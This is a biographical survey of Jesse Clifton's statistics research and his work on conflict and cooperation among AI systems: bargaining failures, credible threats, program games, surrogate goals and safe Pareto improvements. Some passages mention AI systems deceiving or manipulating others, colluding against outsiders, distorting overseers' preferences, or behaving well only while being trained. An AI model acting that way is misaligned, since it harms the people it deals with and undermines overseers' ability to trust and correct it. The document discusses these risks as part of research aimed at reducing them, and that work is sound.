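# Jesse Clifton: career and main works

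## Doctoral work in statistics at North Carolina State University

Jesse Clifton trained in statistics and then worked mainly on conflict and cooperation among AI systems. In 2019 he was a doctoral student in statistics at North Carolina State University, in Raleigh, and wrote a research agenda on AI conflict for the London charity now called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). He led CLR's research on the causes of conflict, worked for the Cooperative AI Foundation, and became CLR's executive director. He stepped down in January 2025, having come to doubt that anyone can tell whether work to reduce suffering in the far future helps or harms. Since then he has worked on grantmaking and the theory of altruistic choice.

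It is unclear whether Clifton finished the doctorate, and there is no known public record of a completed dissertation. His supervisor was the statistician Eric Laber, whose curriculum vitae from about 2019 lists him as a current student with the topic "Perturbation-based Thompson Sampling" and the year 2022, which must have been a forecast. A version of CLR's staff page from 2023 or later described Clifton, the executive director, as "also a PhD student in statistics".

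Clifton's doctoral research was in reinforcement learning, which means learning which actions to take from the rewards of earlier actions. *Statistical Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists gaming, robotics and online advertising among the fields where it has succeeded. In a game, a reliable simulator can supply as much data as the programmer wants. *Parameterized Exploration* (Clifton, Wu and Laber, 2019) is aimed at problems where data are "scarce, noisy, and expensive", such as a doctor choosing a series of treatments, a phone application prompting its user to exercise, or a health ministry deciding where to send help in an epidemic. These problems may involve only a few dozen decisions, and a bad one can harm someone's health.

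### Q-learning, from the last decision backwards

Statisticians call a plan for such a series of choices a dynamic treatment regime. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a set of rules, one for each decision point, that determine the next treatment from what the doctor has learned so far. A regime for breast cancer might start with surgery and six cycles of chemotherapy, then continue with a hormone drug if no cancer remains or six more cycles if some does. The task is to use data on past patients to find the regime with the best average outcome.

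Q-learning, the standard tool for this, is a family of methods that estimate the long-run value of each action in each situation and choose the one with the highest value. It began in computer science in 1989, and Susan Murphy later combined it with regression and the statistical theory of cause and effect. Clifton and Laber reviewed both traditions in *Q-Learning* (2020), published in the *Annual Review of Statistics and Its Application*. They describe the version with a fixed number of decisions as the standard method in personalised medicine.

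Take a trial with two decisions. A patient arrives with measurements X₁ and receives treatment A₁. The doctor then takes new measurements X₂ and gives treatment A₂, and at the end observes an outcome Y, where larger is better. Write H₂ for everything known just before the second decision, that is X₁, A₁ and X₂. The analysis starts at the end, with a regression that predicts the outcome from the history and the second treatment:

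Q₂(h₂, a₂) = E(Y | H₂ = h₂, A₂ = a₂)

This gives the second rule at once: for each history, choose the treatment with the higher predicted outcome. The statistician then goes back to the first decision, but does not regress Y on the first treatment. Each patient gets a new outcome, namely the prediction under the better of the two second treatments, whichever one that patient in fact received. A regression of this constructed outcome on X₁ and A₁ estimates

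Q₁(x₁, a₁) = E(max over a₂ of Q₂(H₂, a₂) | X₁ = x₁, A₁ = a₁)

and the first rule again picks the treatment with the higher value. With more than two decisions the same step repeats until it reaches the first. The reason for the detour is that a good opening treatment may pay off only when the right treatment follows. If half the patients in the trial got the wrong second treatment, their raw outcomes would make the first one look worse than it is.

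Li, Freeman and Wang, in *Q-Learning Based Methods for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, a chapter that draws in part on the 2020 review, work through a case with data that mimic a trial on obesity in 210 adolescents. At each of two points the trial assigns either meal-replacement shakes or a conventional diet, and the outcome is the percentage fall in body mass index (BMI) over twelve months. Their fitted rule for the first decision recommends shakes when

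11.11 + 0.74 × (own BMI) − 1.23 × (parent's BMI)

is above zero. An adolescent with a BMI of 35.8 whose parent has 31.6 scores about −1.2 and should keep to the conventional diet; one with 36.8 and a parent at 30.3 scores about 1.1 and should get the shakes.

Researchers can conclude that such a rule improves outcomes only under assumptions about the data. Every feasible treatment must have some chance of being given to every kind of patient, and no unrecorded factor may influence both the choice of treatment and the outcome. A trial that randomises patients afresh at each decision ensures the second condition, but researchers cannot verify it from ordinary medical records.

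Even with a perfect trial, it is hard to say how sure one should be of the answer. Clifton and Laber wrote of Q-learning and "the inferential difficulties for which it is infamous", which come from the maximum in the formula for Q₁. Suppose that two treatments work equally well for some group of patients. Each estimate is the truth plus noise, and the method takes the larger estimate, which on average lies above the truth. More data reduce this bias, but they reduce the standard error at the same rate, so the bias never becomes negligible relative to it. The maximum also has a corner where the two treatments tie, and the usual proof that an estimate is normally distributed in large samples requires a smooth function. In Li and colleagues' one-decision example, the regression coefficients are jointly normal in large samples, but the estimated value of the best rule is not normal. An ordinary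 confidence interval for that value can therefore mislead even when the regression model is correct. With two decisions, the problem also affects the first-stage regression, because that regression uses these maxima as its outcome.

The regression model may also be wrong. An alternative method, A-learning, models only the differences between treatments rather than the whole expected outcome. It is more reliable when the outcome model is wrong, but uses data less efficiently when that model is right. Clifton found a similar trade-off in his own experiments.

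### Parameterized Exploration

The analyst in the obesity example works from a finished trial, but a phone application has to learn while it is already advising people. It must therefore also choose how often to try an action that currently looks inferior, in case the current estimate is wrong. This is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Exploration is most useful at the start, when there is time to use what it uncovers, and has no use at the last step. Common rules of thumb ignore this or reduce exploration at a rate fixed in advance.

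The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. There are several actions ("arms"), each with an unknown average reward, and a known number of steps T. The measure of failure is regret, the total reward lost by comparison with always choosing the best arm. Clifton and colleagues took three well-known ways of exploring. One, ε-greedy, mostly picks the arm with the best record and now and then picks at random. Upper confidence bound exploration picks the arm whose average could plausibly be highest. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each arm at random, according to the present uncertainty, and picks the arm with the highest draw. Each has a dial that sets the amount of exploration, and the paper's proposal was to turn the dial along a curve:

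η(T, t, θ) = θ₀ / (1 + exp[−θ₂(T − t − θ₁)])

Here T − t is the number of steps left, θ₀ is the upper limit on exploration, θ₁ is the number of steps left when exploration falls to half that limit, and θ₂ sets how steeply it falls.

To find good values for the three numbers, the agent (the program that makes the choices) runs simulations. At each step it draws possible versions of the world from its current uncertainty about the reward distributions, runs the decision problem in each under various curves, and keeps the curve with the lowest average regret. It then sets the dial to that curve's value for the current step, takes one real action, observes the reward, updates its estimates and starts again. An earlier version used a single best estimate of the world instead of many draws. In preliminary runs, when the early data led to a wrong ranking of the arms and too low an estimate of the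 noise, that agent stopped exploring and stayed with a poor arm for a long time.

In a test with two arms, rewards of 0 or 1, and 50 steps, tuned Thompson sampling had a mean regret of 1.02, compared with 2.39 for the standard version and 1.50 for the Gittins index, which is close to the best possible policy for a given prior belief. The improvement over standard Thompson sampling is far larger than chance variation across the 192 runs would explain. The lead over the Gittins index is a little under two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, which is only weak evidence that tuning beats the index.

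Tuning did less well with five arms. Tuned Thompson sampling had a regret of 2.88, compared with 2.57 when the exploration parameter decreased as 1/t. Tuned ε-greedy had a regret of 3.08, compared with 2.67 when ε was fixed at 0.05. With normally distributed rewards, tuning helped most when the noise was small. With noisy rewards and two arms, the tuned confidence-bound rule had a regret of 5.41, compared with 5.02 for an untuned schedule, a difference of about one standard error. In a problem modelled on HeartSteps, a phone application that encourages walking, tuned ε-greedy did slightly better than the best fixed schedule (1.31 against 1.47).

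The most instructive test concerned diabetes. The authors simulated 15 patients with type 1 diabetes, and at each step the agent decided whether each should use insulin. Rewards fell as blood glucose moved away from normal. Glucose in the simulator depended on the previous two time points, and the agent had to estimate that dependence in order to tune its exploration. It did so in three ways: with a linear model of the correct form, with a linear model that left out the earlier of the two time points, and with a flexible nonparametric model, which assumes no particular formula. Mean total rewards, where closer to zero is better, were:

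| Exploration schedule | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned with the correct linear model | −13.08 | −16.92 |
| Tuned with the incomplete linear model | −13.39 | −25.10 |
| Tuned with the nonparametric model | −30.40 | −52.80 |
| Best untuned rule | −17.57 | −33.83 |
| Worst untuned rule | −22.93 | −57.23 |

Tuning with a good model halved the loss of the best rule of thumb over 50 steps, but tuning with a bad one was much worse than not tuning at all. The flexible nonparametric model did badly, which is a little surprising because it included both earlier time points and was in that sense correct, while the incomplete linear model was false and still did well. The nonparametric model had too few data, so its estimates varied widely. An agent that plans by simulation is affected by its simulator's errors, and it can do better with a crude model whose estimates are stable than with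 a more faithful one it can't estimate reliably. Clifton and colleagues concluded that users would need a diagnostic to tell when a model is good enough to tune with, and left that for later work, along with any theoretical bound on regret. The winning model had the advantage of having exactly the same form as the simulator that produced the data, which will not happen in a clinic.

Liu, Clifton and colleagues returned to the same worry in a later paper on epidemics, *Deep Spatial Q-Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2023). They studied how to choose which of many linked places to treat each day when resources are short. With 100 places and a yes-or-no choice for each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible allocations before any budget limit. They compared planning with an explicit model of the disease against a form of Q-learning that needs no such model and pools data across places. For exploration,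 they refitted the Q-learning regressions with random weights on the observations. This is a perturbation-based relative of Thompson sampling, and so close to the dissertation topic on Laber's list. On simulated networks, planning with the explicit model did well when the model was right or moderately wrong, but did much worse as the error grew. Q-learning with a graph neural network, which learns how to summarise the state of a place's neighbours, was the only method that beat random allocation in every setting. It also did better in a simulation based on the West African Ebola outbreak of 2013–2015, even though the rival planner had the correct form of model.

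Thompson sampling has since come closer to use with patients. Using studies based on real multi-stage trials, Norwood, Davidian and Laber (2024) found in *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials* that it can improve the outcomes of patients in a trial without weakening the comparisons made afterwards.

### The problem he turned to in 2019

The agenda that Clifton wrote in 2019 was about AI systems that interact with one another. Such systems choose their behaviour based on what the others are likely to do, unlike a virus or a patient's metabolism, which may also be hard to predict. CLR was interested in the subject because of its concern with s-risks, which are risks of events that would bring about suffering on a cosmically significant scale. A conflict between very powerful AI systems might be one source of them. Much of the work also falls under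 cooperative AI, which is research on how AI systems can help people and machines reach outcomes that are better for all parties.

A small game illustrates most of the ideas used in this work. Two players, A and B, each choose X or Y without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses X | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
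| A chooses Y | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by switching alone. Both choosing X is an equilibrium because A has no reason to switch and B, who would prefer that both chose Y, would get 0 instead of 1 by switching alone. Both choosing Y is an equilibrium for the same reason, with the roles reversed. Both outcomes are also Pareto-efficient, meaning that no player can be made better off without making another worse off. A mismatch is inefficient because both players would do better by matching on either X or Y.

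This makes the game a bargaining problem, a situation with several efficient outcomes over which the players' preferences conflict, and in which all lose if they fail to agree. Even players who reason well may fail to agree. A may hold out for X and B for Y, each hoping the other will give way, and then both get nothing. In a third equilibrium, each player picks at random, choosing their favoured action three times in four. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, yet they mismatch in five cases out of eight, and each expects a payoff of 0.75, less than the 1 that either would get by accepting the other's preferred agreement.

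## Research director, the agenda on AI conflict, and the Cooperative AI Foundation

Clifton joined CLR when it was still called the Foundational Research Institute and was part of the Effective Altruism Foundation, which had just moved from Berlin to London with a staff of six. In its plans for 2020, the foundation reported that he had joined the research team part-time during his doctorate. The team still had no lead researcher with academic experience and management skills, and the staff hoped that he would take the job in the middle of 2020. He had the job by 6 March 2020, when the institute took its new name and listed his appointment as research director among the changes of the past year (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

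The organisation had earlier run projects on farm animals, global health and the effective altruism community, and had since narrowed its work to s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* gives its reasons for concentrating on AI conflict, quoting the preface to Clifton's agenda. Suffering on a vast scale might come from malevolence, accident or conflict, and the staff thought conflict was among the most important, tractable and neglected of these sources. They worried most about threats. Someone who wants a concession from an altruist can threaten to cause the suffering the altruist wants to prevent, and may carry out the threat if bargaining fails. The preface cites the Cold War as a precedent but does not estimate how likely any of this is.

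### Why capable agents might fight

Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2019 and published in January 2020, sets out a research programme on preventing conflicts between transformative AI systems, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It starts from an old puzzle about war. Fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, so rational opponents should prefer a settlement that gives each side what it expects from the war without the destruction. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why they might still fight. They may be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement, they may have private information about their own strength and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide.

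Clifton, following an argument by Robert Powell, gave little weight to indivisible stakes as a cause of conflict. Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 10, war would cost each of them 2, and both accept that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Fighting is worth 4 to the first country and 2 to the second. A lottery that awards the whole territory with the same odds is worth 6 and 4, so both countries do better without dividing it. But they must agree on the odds and both honour the result, so private information and lack of trust can still lead to war.

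Trust is hardest when power is shifting. A country that expects to be stronger in ten years can't easily bind itself now to keep a bargain then, so its rival may prefer to attack early. In a March 2021 overview of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research, Clifton mentioned the view that Sparta went to war for this reason, to forestall the growing power of Athens. He also cited some experimental support, a study in which people playing a war game fought much more often when nothing enforced their commitments.

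Private information can prevent a settlement even when both sides would keep it. Clifton drew on a result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay for cases where the costs of war are known but each side knows only its own strength. A settlement that always avoids war must offer each side what its strongest possible version would expect from fighting, because a weaker version can pretend to be that strong. Suppose the prize is again worth 10 and each side, if strong, would expect to win 7 before costs. Their combined demands come to 14 minus the costs of war, which exceeds the prize unless war costs each side at least 2. War is therefore harder to avoid when its costs are low. Clifton added that real opponents may not know each other's costs and may disagree about how strength affects the chance of winning.

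Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off and comes too late to change the victim's choice, so standard theory predicts that a rational victim will ignore a one-off threat. This prediction fails if the threatener can commit in advance to carrying out the threat. An AI system might do this by modifying itself or building a successor, then letting others inspect the result.

The same ability could make peace easier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that the players can cooperate in a program game, where each submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts. It is an equilibrium for both to submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to mine, otherwise defect", and the two copies then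 cooperate. But the ability to see what a rival has committed to could also lead to a commitment race, in which each side tries to commit first. Two drivers heading for each other both have a reason to throw out the steering wheel first, provided the other can see it, but if both do it at once, they crash. Clifton did not claim to know whether more transparency would make such races less likely. It lets a country detect a rival's doomsday device before it works, but it also lets the rival show that it has one.

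### What the agenda asked researchers to do

The programme has six parts after the introduction. The part on strategy and governance covers questions such as whether one dominant AI power would be safer than several, and the part on credibility includes program games. In the part on peaceful bargaining, Clifton looked for strategies that rational agents would prefer to fighting, for example a commitment to carry out a threat only if the other side refuses a specified split. He conceded that this is brittle, since it fails when the two sides calculate the fair split differently. He also discussed surrogate goals, an idea he took from Tobias Baumann. An agent with a surrogate goal credibly comes to act as if it cared about something worthless to it, in the hope that threateners will target that instead. In Clifton's example, a victim who would have lost 10 from a threat being carried out then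 loses nothing. The later theory of safe Pareto improvements grew from this idea.

Clifton sketched a general machine-learning method that covers several existing ones. Two developers agree on a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for both parties together, and train agents to maximise it. Each agent also needs a rule for detecting when the other has stopped cooperating and a punishment to use in response. Clifton called permanent punishment, the textbook choice, "an extremely dangerous strategy", and it did poorly in tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He asked how quickly cooperation breaks down as agents see less of each other's actions, how to extend the methods to private information and to more than two players, and how one agent could verify another's inner workings in practice. He also wondered whether training many agents together would produce human habits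 such as accepting a loss to punish an unfair offer.

The part on humans in the loop deals with AI systems that people control or that learn from people. The final part, on the foundations of rational agency, is the most speculative. It includes a puzzle that Caspar Oesterheld adapted from a letter Douglas Hofstadter sent to 20 acquaintances in 1983. Oesterheld's version tells the 20 recipients that they were all chosen for their rationality and asks each to answer C or D. Anyone who answers C gives each of the others $2, and anyone who answers D gains $5. Each receives $38 if all answer C, but only $5 if all answer D. No one's answer affects anyone else's, so ordinary reasoning favours D. But a participant who expects the others to think alike may treat an answer of C as evidence that the rest will also choose C. Clifton thought the question deserved study because AI systems might face choices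 of this kind on an enormous scale.

### Agents that reason well and still miss each other

In April, three months after the agenda appeared, Clifton (2020) argued in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* that an agent can pass every test its developer sets and still fail when it meets someone else's agent. In the previous section's game with the actions X and Y, one company might train its agents against each other until they all choose X, while another company's agents all settle on Y. Within each company, no agent could gain by changing its action alone. But when an agent from one company plays an agent from the other, both get nothing in every round.

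A shared idea of fairness would not be enough to prevent this. Suppose both companies want the players to take turns getting the better outcome, for an average of 2 each. If one company's agents start with X and the other's start with Y, the agents will alternate as intended but never match. To solve this equilibrium selection problem, the developers have to agree on the particular strategies as well as the goal.

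Clifton thought that people had paid less attention to the matching problem about beliefs. In the agenda's example, a victim loses 5 by giving in to a threat and 10 if the threatener carries it out. The victim should give in if it thinks the chance that the threatener has bound itself is above one half, and a threatener able to bind itself will do so if it expects the victim to give in. If the threatener believes the victim puts the chance at 70 per cent, but the victim puts it at 30, the threatener commits itself, the victim refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If they had started from the same probability, and both knew it, either the victim would have given in or the threatener would have made no threat. These starting probabilities are called priors. Two careful developers could easily build agents with different priors, because evidence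 about a stranger's hidden commitments is scarce and the stranger has reasons to mislead.

The remedies he listed all require developers to coordinate. They could build a single agent together, agree on a matching set of agents, or at least agree on procedures for the most dangerous encounters, including a common method of estimating probabilities from evidence that both sides can see. The writer of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, commented that the main difficulty is not knowing who your partner is. Clifton agreed, but added that developers can in theory arrange in advance for their agents to know this. The newsletter's writer replied that developers who could do that would deploy one agent instead of two. Clifton had written in the post that it was unclear how likely developers were to build a single agent, so solutions requiring less cooperation also mattered.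 Even those are hard to arrange, because rival companies or governments would have to discuss how their systems bargain before they had any dispute to settle.

In the March 2021 overview, Clifton argued against leaving AI conflict for later, more intelligent systems to solve, because intelligence alone does not give agents a common prior or a common way of choosing between equilibria. He granted that very intelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, and that people with trustworthy AI assistants will be better placed to work on the problem.

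### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

CLR then tested part of this argument by experiment. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers had mostly tested cooperation in games with one obvious cooperative outcome, which hides the difficulty of choosing between several. The first author, Julian Stastny of the University of Tübingen, came to CLR through its 2020 summer research fellowship and did part of the work as an intern there. Clifton was the last of the six authors.

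The X and Y game is easy to resolve because it treats the two players alike. They can toss a coin that both can see, which satisfies any impartial standard of fairness. Clifton and his coauthors therefore changed the payoffs so that matching on one action gives the players 4 and 1, and matching on the other gives them 2 each. Someone who wants the largest total prefers the first outcome (5 against 4), while someone who cares most about the worse-off player prefers the second. A coin toss between the two gives 3 and 1.5 on average, which has the largest product and is therefore best by the standard that John Nash proposed in 1950. Each choice follows from a respectable principle, and two developers who follow different principles have what the paper calls a normative disagreement.

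They used four environments. One is the game just described, played repeatedly, which is a bargaining problem. Two others, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single cooperative solution. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid, earn 1 for any coin they pick up, and lose 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. The fourth environment is a new version of the Coin Game that is also a bargaining problem. One coin can only be collected by both players together, and it benefits one of them more. The other can only be collected by the player of its colour. Always taking the joint coin gives the largest total payoff, but a developer who dislikes inequality would let the disadvantaged player sometimes take the other coin.

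The authors trained agents with two methods. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent adjusts its behaviour while accounting for how this will affect what the other learns next. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which follows Clifton's approach, an agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function, and a punishment for partners who depart from that policy. After training, the authors paired agents from separate training runs and scored each pair from 0 (failure) to 1 (the best possible result), using whichever of the competing welfare functions gave the higher score.

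Agents from separate runs usually cooperated in the two games with one cooperative solution. In the bargaining problems they did somewhat worse even when they shared a welfare function, and much worse when they didn't share one. The scores below are for tit-for-tat agents in the new Coin Game. Some accept only the largest total, some only a welfare function that penalises inequality, and some both.

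| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts largest total | Second agent accepts less inequality | Second agent accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same disagreement scored 0.12 with one assignment of roles and 0.92 with the roles reversed, probably because the game favors one player. If the disadvantaged player values equality and occasionally takes an extra coin, a partner that maximizes the total treats this as cheating and punishes it. If the disadvantaged player is the one maximizing the total, it never takes the extra coin, so there is nothing to punish. A difference in principles therefore does harm when one player claims something the other's principle forbids, which doesn't always happen.

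The LOLA results in this game also warrant caution. Nearly all the LOLA agents learned fairly equal outcomes, and the authors labelled the ones slightly nearer the largest total as "utilitarian", so the comparison hardly tests a real disagreement. In the simpler repeated game, however, LOLA settled on different efficient outcomes in different runs, and agents from those runs then failed to coordinate with each other.

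As a remedy, the authors proposed norm-adaptive agents, which can follow any principle on a list. Before punishing a partner, such an agent checks whether the partner is following another principle on its list, and if so picks again from the list. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making the second agent adaptive raised the score to 0.69, and making the first agent adaptive raised it to 0.91. Pairs failed to coordinate only when their lists shared no principle.

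However, an agent that accepts either principle ends up following the one its stubborn partner prefers, so every developer has some reason to build a stubborn agent. No design removes this incentive, as the X and Y game shows. If B's agent always plays Y, A can either accept a payoff of 1, which rewards B for being stubborn, or refuse and get nothing. Stastny and colleagues also assumed that each agent knows exactly what the other wants, which makes it much easier to distinguish honest disagreement from cheating. An agent that could hide what it wants could present a greedy demand as a principle.

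### The Cooperative AI Foundation and differential progress

One of Stastny's co-authors was Allan Dafoe, then at DeepMind, who had recently helped name the field. According to GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which summarizes a paper by Dafoe and others, that paper led to the creation of a $15 million foundation. A commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation on 4 May 2021. The money came from a Swiss funder then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, later Polaris Ventures and now Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation makes grants, runs workshops and seminars, and supports students. Clifton worked there as a research analyst while continuing as a researcher at CLR, and he later became a trustee.

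In the agenda, Clifton warned that a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective and more common. He returned to the harmful uses of cooperative skills on 10 March 2022 in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), a seminar with Sammy Martin, a doctoral student at King's College London. An agent that understands others can find deals that suit them, but it can also deceive and manipulate them. Similarly, the means of committing to a peace agreement can be used to commit to a threat. Clifton and Martin argued that the foundation, which funds work on cooperative skills, should therefore favour skills that reliably raise social welfare over those that also help agents deceive or threaten others. They called this differential progress on cooperative intelligence.

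The Cooperative AI Foundation adopted the policy. The test in its *Mission* statement is whether a capability increases welfare "in a wide range of environments", relative to capabilities that are also useful for harm. But according to the statement, researchers have yet to define cooperative intelligence fully, and Clifton and Martin described their own work on measuring it as "early-stage".

Stastny's experiments show how hard it would be to measure cooperative intelligence. The ability to detect and punish defection sustains cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the new Coin Game it caused cooperation to collapse after an honest disagreement. Whether it counts as a cooperative skill depends on which environments the tester includes and how the tester measures welfare. Stastny and his colleagues scored each pair by the more favourable of two standards because they could not justify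 using only one, and anyone designing a general test of cooperative intelligence would face the same choice. The skills are also hard to separate. An adaptive agent must work out which principle its partner follows, and a stubborn agent could use that same ability to find partners who will give way.

The policy can still be useful despite this, because it requires only a comparison. A funder can reasonably prefer research on recognising a partner's idea of fairness to research on making threats credible, without being able to quantify the value of either. A useful test would pair an agent with weak and trusting partners as well as capable ones, and measure what those partners lose. The foundation has since put effort into evaluation. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, reported 878 submissions from 197 participants to the foundation's Concordia Contest, a competition to build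 cooperative agents from language models. The contest attracted considerable interest, but the number of entries is not evidence that anyone can yet distinguish skill at cooperation from skill at manipulation.

Clifton is third among the 44 listed authors on the foundation's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), published in February 2025. The report sorts failures among groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two of its seven risk factors, information asymmetries and commitment problems, correspond to the explanations of war that Clifton had retained from Fearon. Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same thing but choose incompatible actions, like the two that take turns in the wrong order. Collusion, in which agents cooperate with each other in a way that harms people outside their arrangement, had no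 comparable place in the 2020 agenda, which was about agents that fail to cooperate.

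## Papers on commitment and bargaining with DiGiovanni and Macé

Between 2022 and 2024 Clifton developed two ideas from the 2019 agenda, credible commitment and surrogate goals, with two researchers who had come to CLR as summer fellows. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has a master's degree in statistics from the University of Michigan, came in 2020, and Nicolas Macé came in 2021. By 2022 both belonged to the seven-person Causes of Conflict group, which Clifton led. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) describes a sudden shortage of money that year. CLR cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 per cent, and staff took voluntary pay cuts.

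A group of lead researchers and a director of operations had run CLR together. In 2023, the organisation moved to a single executive director and appointed Clifton, as he reported in a review of the year. Three people left the staff that year and two joined.

### Whether capable AI systems would fight at all

The group's work still faced an objection Clifton had taken up in his 2021 overview, that AI systems clever enough to wage a war should also be clever enough to avoid one. For example, one system might let a rival inspect a copy of it to verify its intentions. If capable systems will avoid conflict unaided, research on AI conflict adds nothing to research on making AI capable and obedient.

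Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) wrote *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a person. Samuel Martin, Clifton's partner in the seminar on differential progress, had a grant from CLR's fund to study whether work on AI conflict duplicates work on alignment.

The series begins with the question of why capable systems might still fight. They may not regard the fight as a loss. In the second post, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton defined a costly conflict as one where some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. A spiteful system, which values harm to its rival for its own sake, may prefer fighting to any settlement the rival would accept.

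Systems may also become able to fight before they become able to avoid fighting. If they can bind themselves credibly and prove what they know, they can overcome distrust and private information. But a system in a close race may find it too risky to stop and install the tools for this, and verifying another system's commitments may be computationally infeasible. Even perfect tools don't prevent miscoordination, in which each side commits to a reasonable demand that conflicts with the other's.

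The case also depended on showing that ordinary alignment work would not be enough. An AI that sincerely tries to do what its overseers want might still be unable to make or verify commitments because of a design fixed early on. It might also gradually distort its overseers' preferences, or act on a misunderstanding of them after a catastrophe has left nobody able to correct it. If alignment fails altogether, developers might still be able to make a system less spiteful by changing its training early, before it learns to behave well only because it is being trained.

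This answers the claim that conflict research could not possibly matter. It doesn't show that such research matters much, and Clifton and colleagues acknowledged that the real disagreements were likely to be about how probable and how large the conflicts are. They tentatively favoured research on the origins of spite and on how to stop obedient systems from locking in disastrous bargaining policies. The Center on Long-Term Risk said the series "didn't get much engagement".

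### Revealing a secret on conditions

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) asked how much players who each have private information could cooperate if the tools for commitment and proof existed. Earlier work on program games had mostly assumed that all players know each other's payoffs and strength.

Their example is a dispute between two countries over territory. Say the territory is worth 1, war costs each country 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country 1 doesn't know whether the army is strong, and makes a single offer. A strong country 2 accepts nothing below 0.7, while a weak one accepts 0.1. Country 1 does best to offer only 0.1 if it thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below three quarters, but a strong country 2 will reject that offer and they will fight.

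Country 2 could invite inspectors to see its army, but they would also learn the location of a weak point, which country 1 could attack. Country 1 would raise its offer only to 0.7, which is what a strong country 2 expects from war, so country 2 would gain nothing from the inspection and would suffer the attack. It therefore doesn't invite the inspectors, and the war happens even though country 2 could have proved its strength.

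DiGiovanni and Clifton gave each player a device with two functions. One selects the player's action, and the other determines which players see its private information. Both can depend on the devices the other players submit. This lets country 2 open its gates on the condition that country 1's device commits country 1 to making a fair offer and not exploiting the weak point. If they split the territory 0.8 to 0.2, a strong country 2 and its opponent each get 0.1 more than they expect from war.

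The main theorem identifies every payoff that such devices can sustain in equilibrium. These are the payoffs of physically possible outcomes in which every player, whatever its private information, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others joined to punish it. Françoise Forges proved a similar result in 2013 for players who cannot verify each other's private information, but her result also required that no player have a reason to lie. That condition can rule out efficient trade between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation. It is unnecessary here because the devices reveal either the truth or nothing.

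The theorem requires strong assumptions. Players can't fake their disclosures, they start from a common prior, and they can all observe the same random signal. They must be able to read one another's devices, and cooperating players must be able to share secrets while hiding them from anyone they are punishing. Some of the equilibria are also inefficient, and players who favour different equilibria still have to settle on one, which is the problem Stastny's agents had faced.

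The devices in the theorem cooperate only with one exact set of partner devices, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a more tolerant program, extending a design by Oesterheld. It simulates the other programs and cooperates if they would reveal their information and cooperate too. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so with a small probability ε each stops simulating and cooperates. They use a shared random signal so that copies stop together. This makes the program slightly exploitable. If ε is 1 per cent, an opponent who cheats can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

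A player that reveals its source code may also reveal its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested storing the secrets separately from the code, or putting copies of both agents in a sealed box where they can inspect each other and send out only permitted results. It is also hard to prove that the code shown is the code that actually runs. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes the related objection that revealing source code "may be impractical". DiGiovanni and Clifton had themselves written that no existing institution or AI system was transparent enough, and they presented their result as an ideal for comparison.

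### A fallback for failed bargains

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025), the group's most developed paper, addresses miscoordination, which commitment and disclosure cannot solve. It builds on Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's idea of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how a game is played that leaves every player at least as well off, however the original game would have gone. In the agenda's territory example, replacing a war with a lottery at the same odds would be an SPI. Surrogate goals are a special case of SPIs.

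Oesterheld and Conitzer had considered people who can't assign probabilities to what their representatives will do. The new paper examined whether players who do assign these probabilities and maximise their expected payoff would choose an SPI of their own accord.

Its example adds a third option to the X and Y game. Two people send AI assistants to agree on a meeting time. A still prefers slot X and B slot Y, and a mismatch still gives both 0, but they can now also meet at slot Z, which is worth 1 to each.

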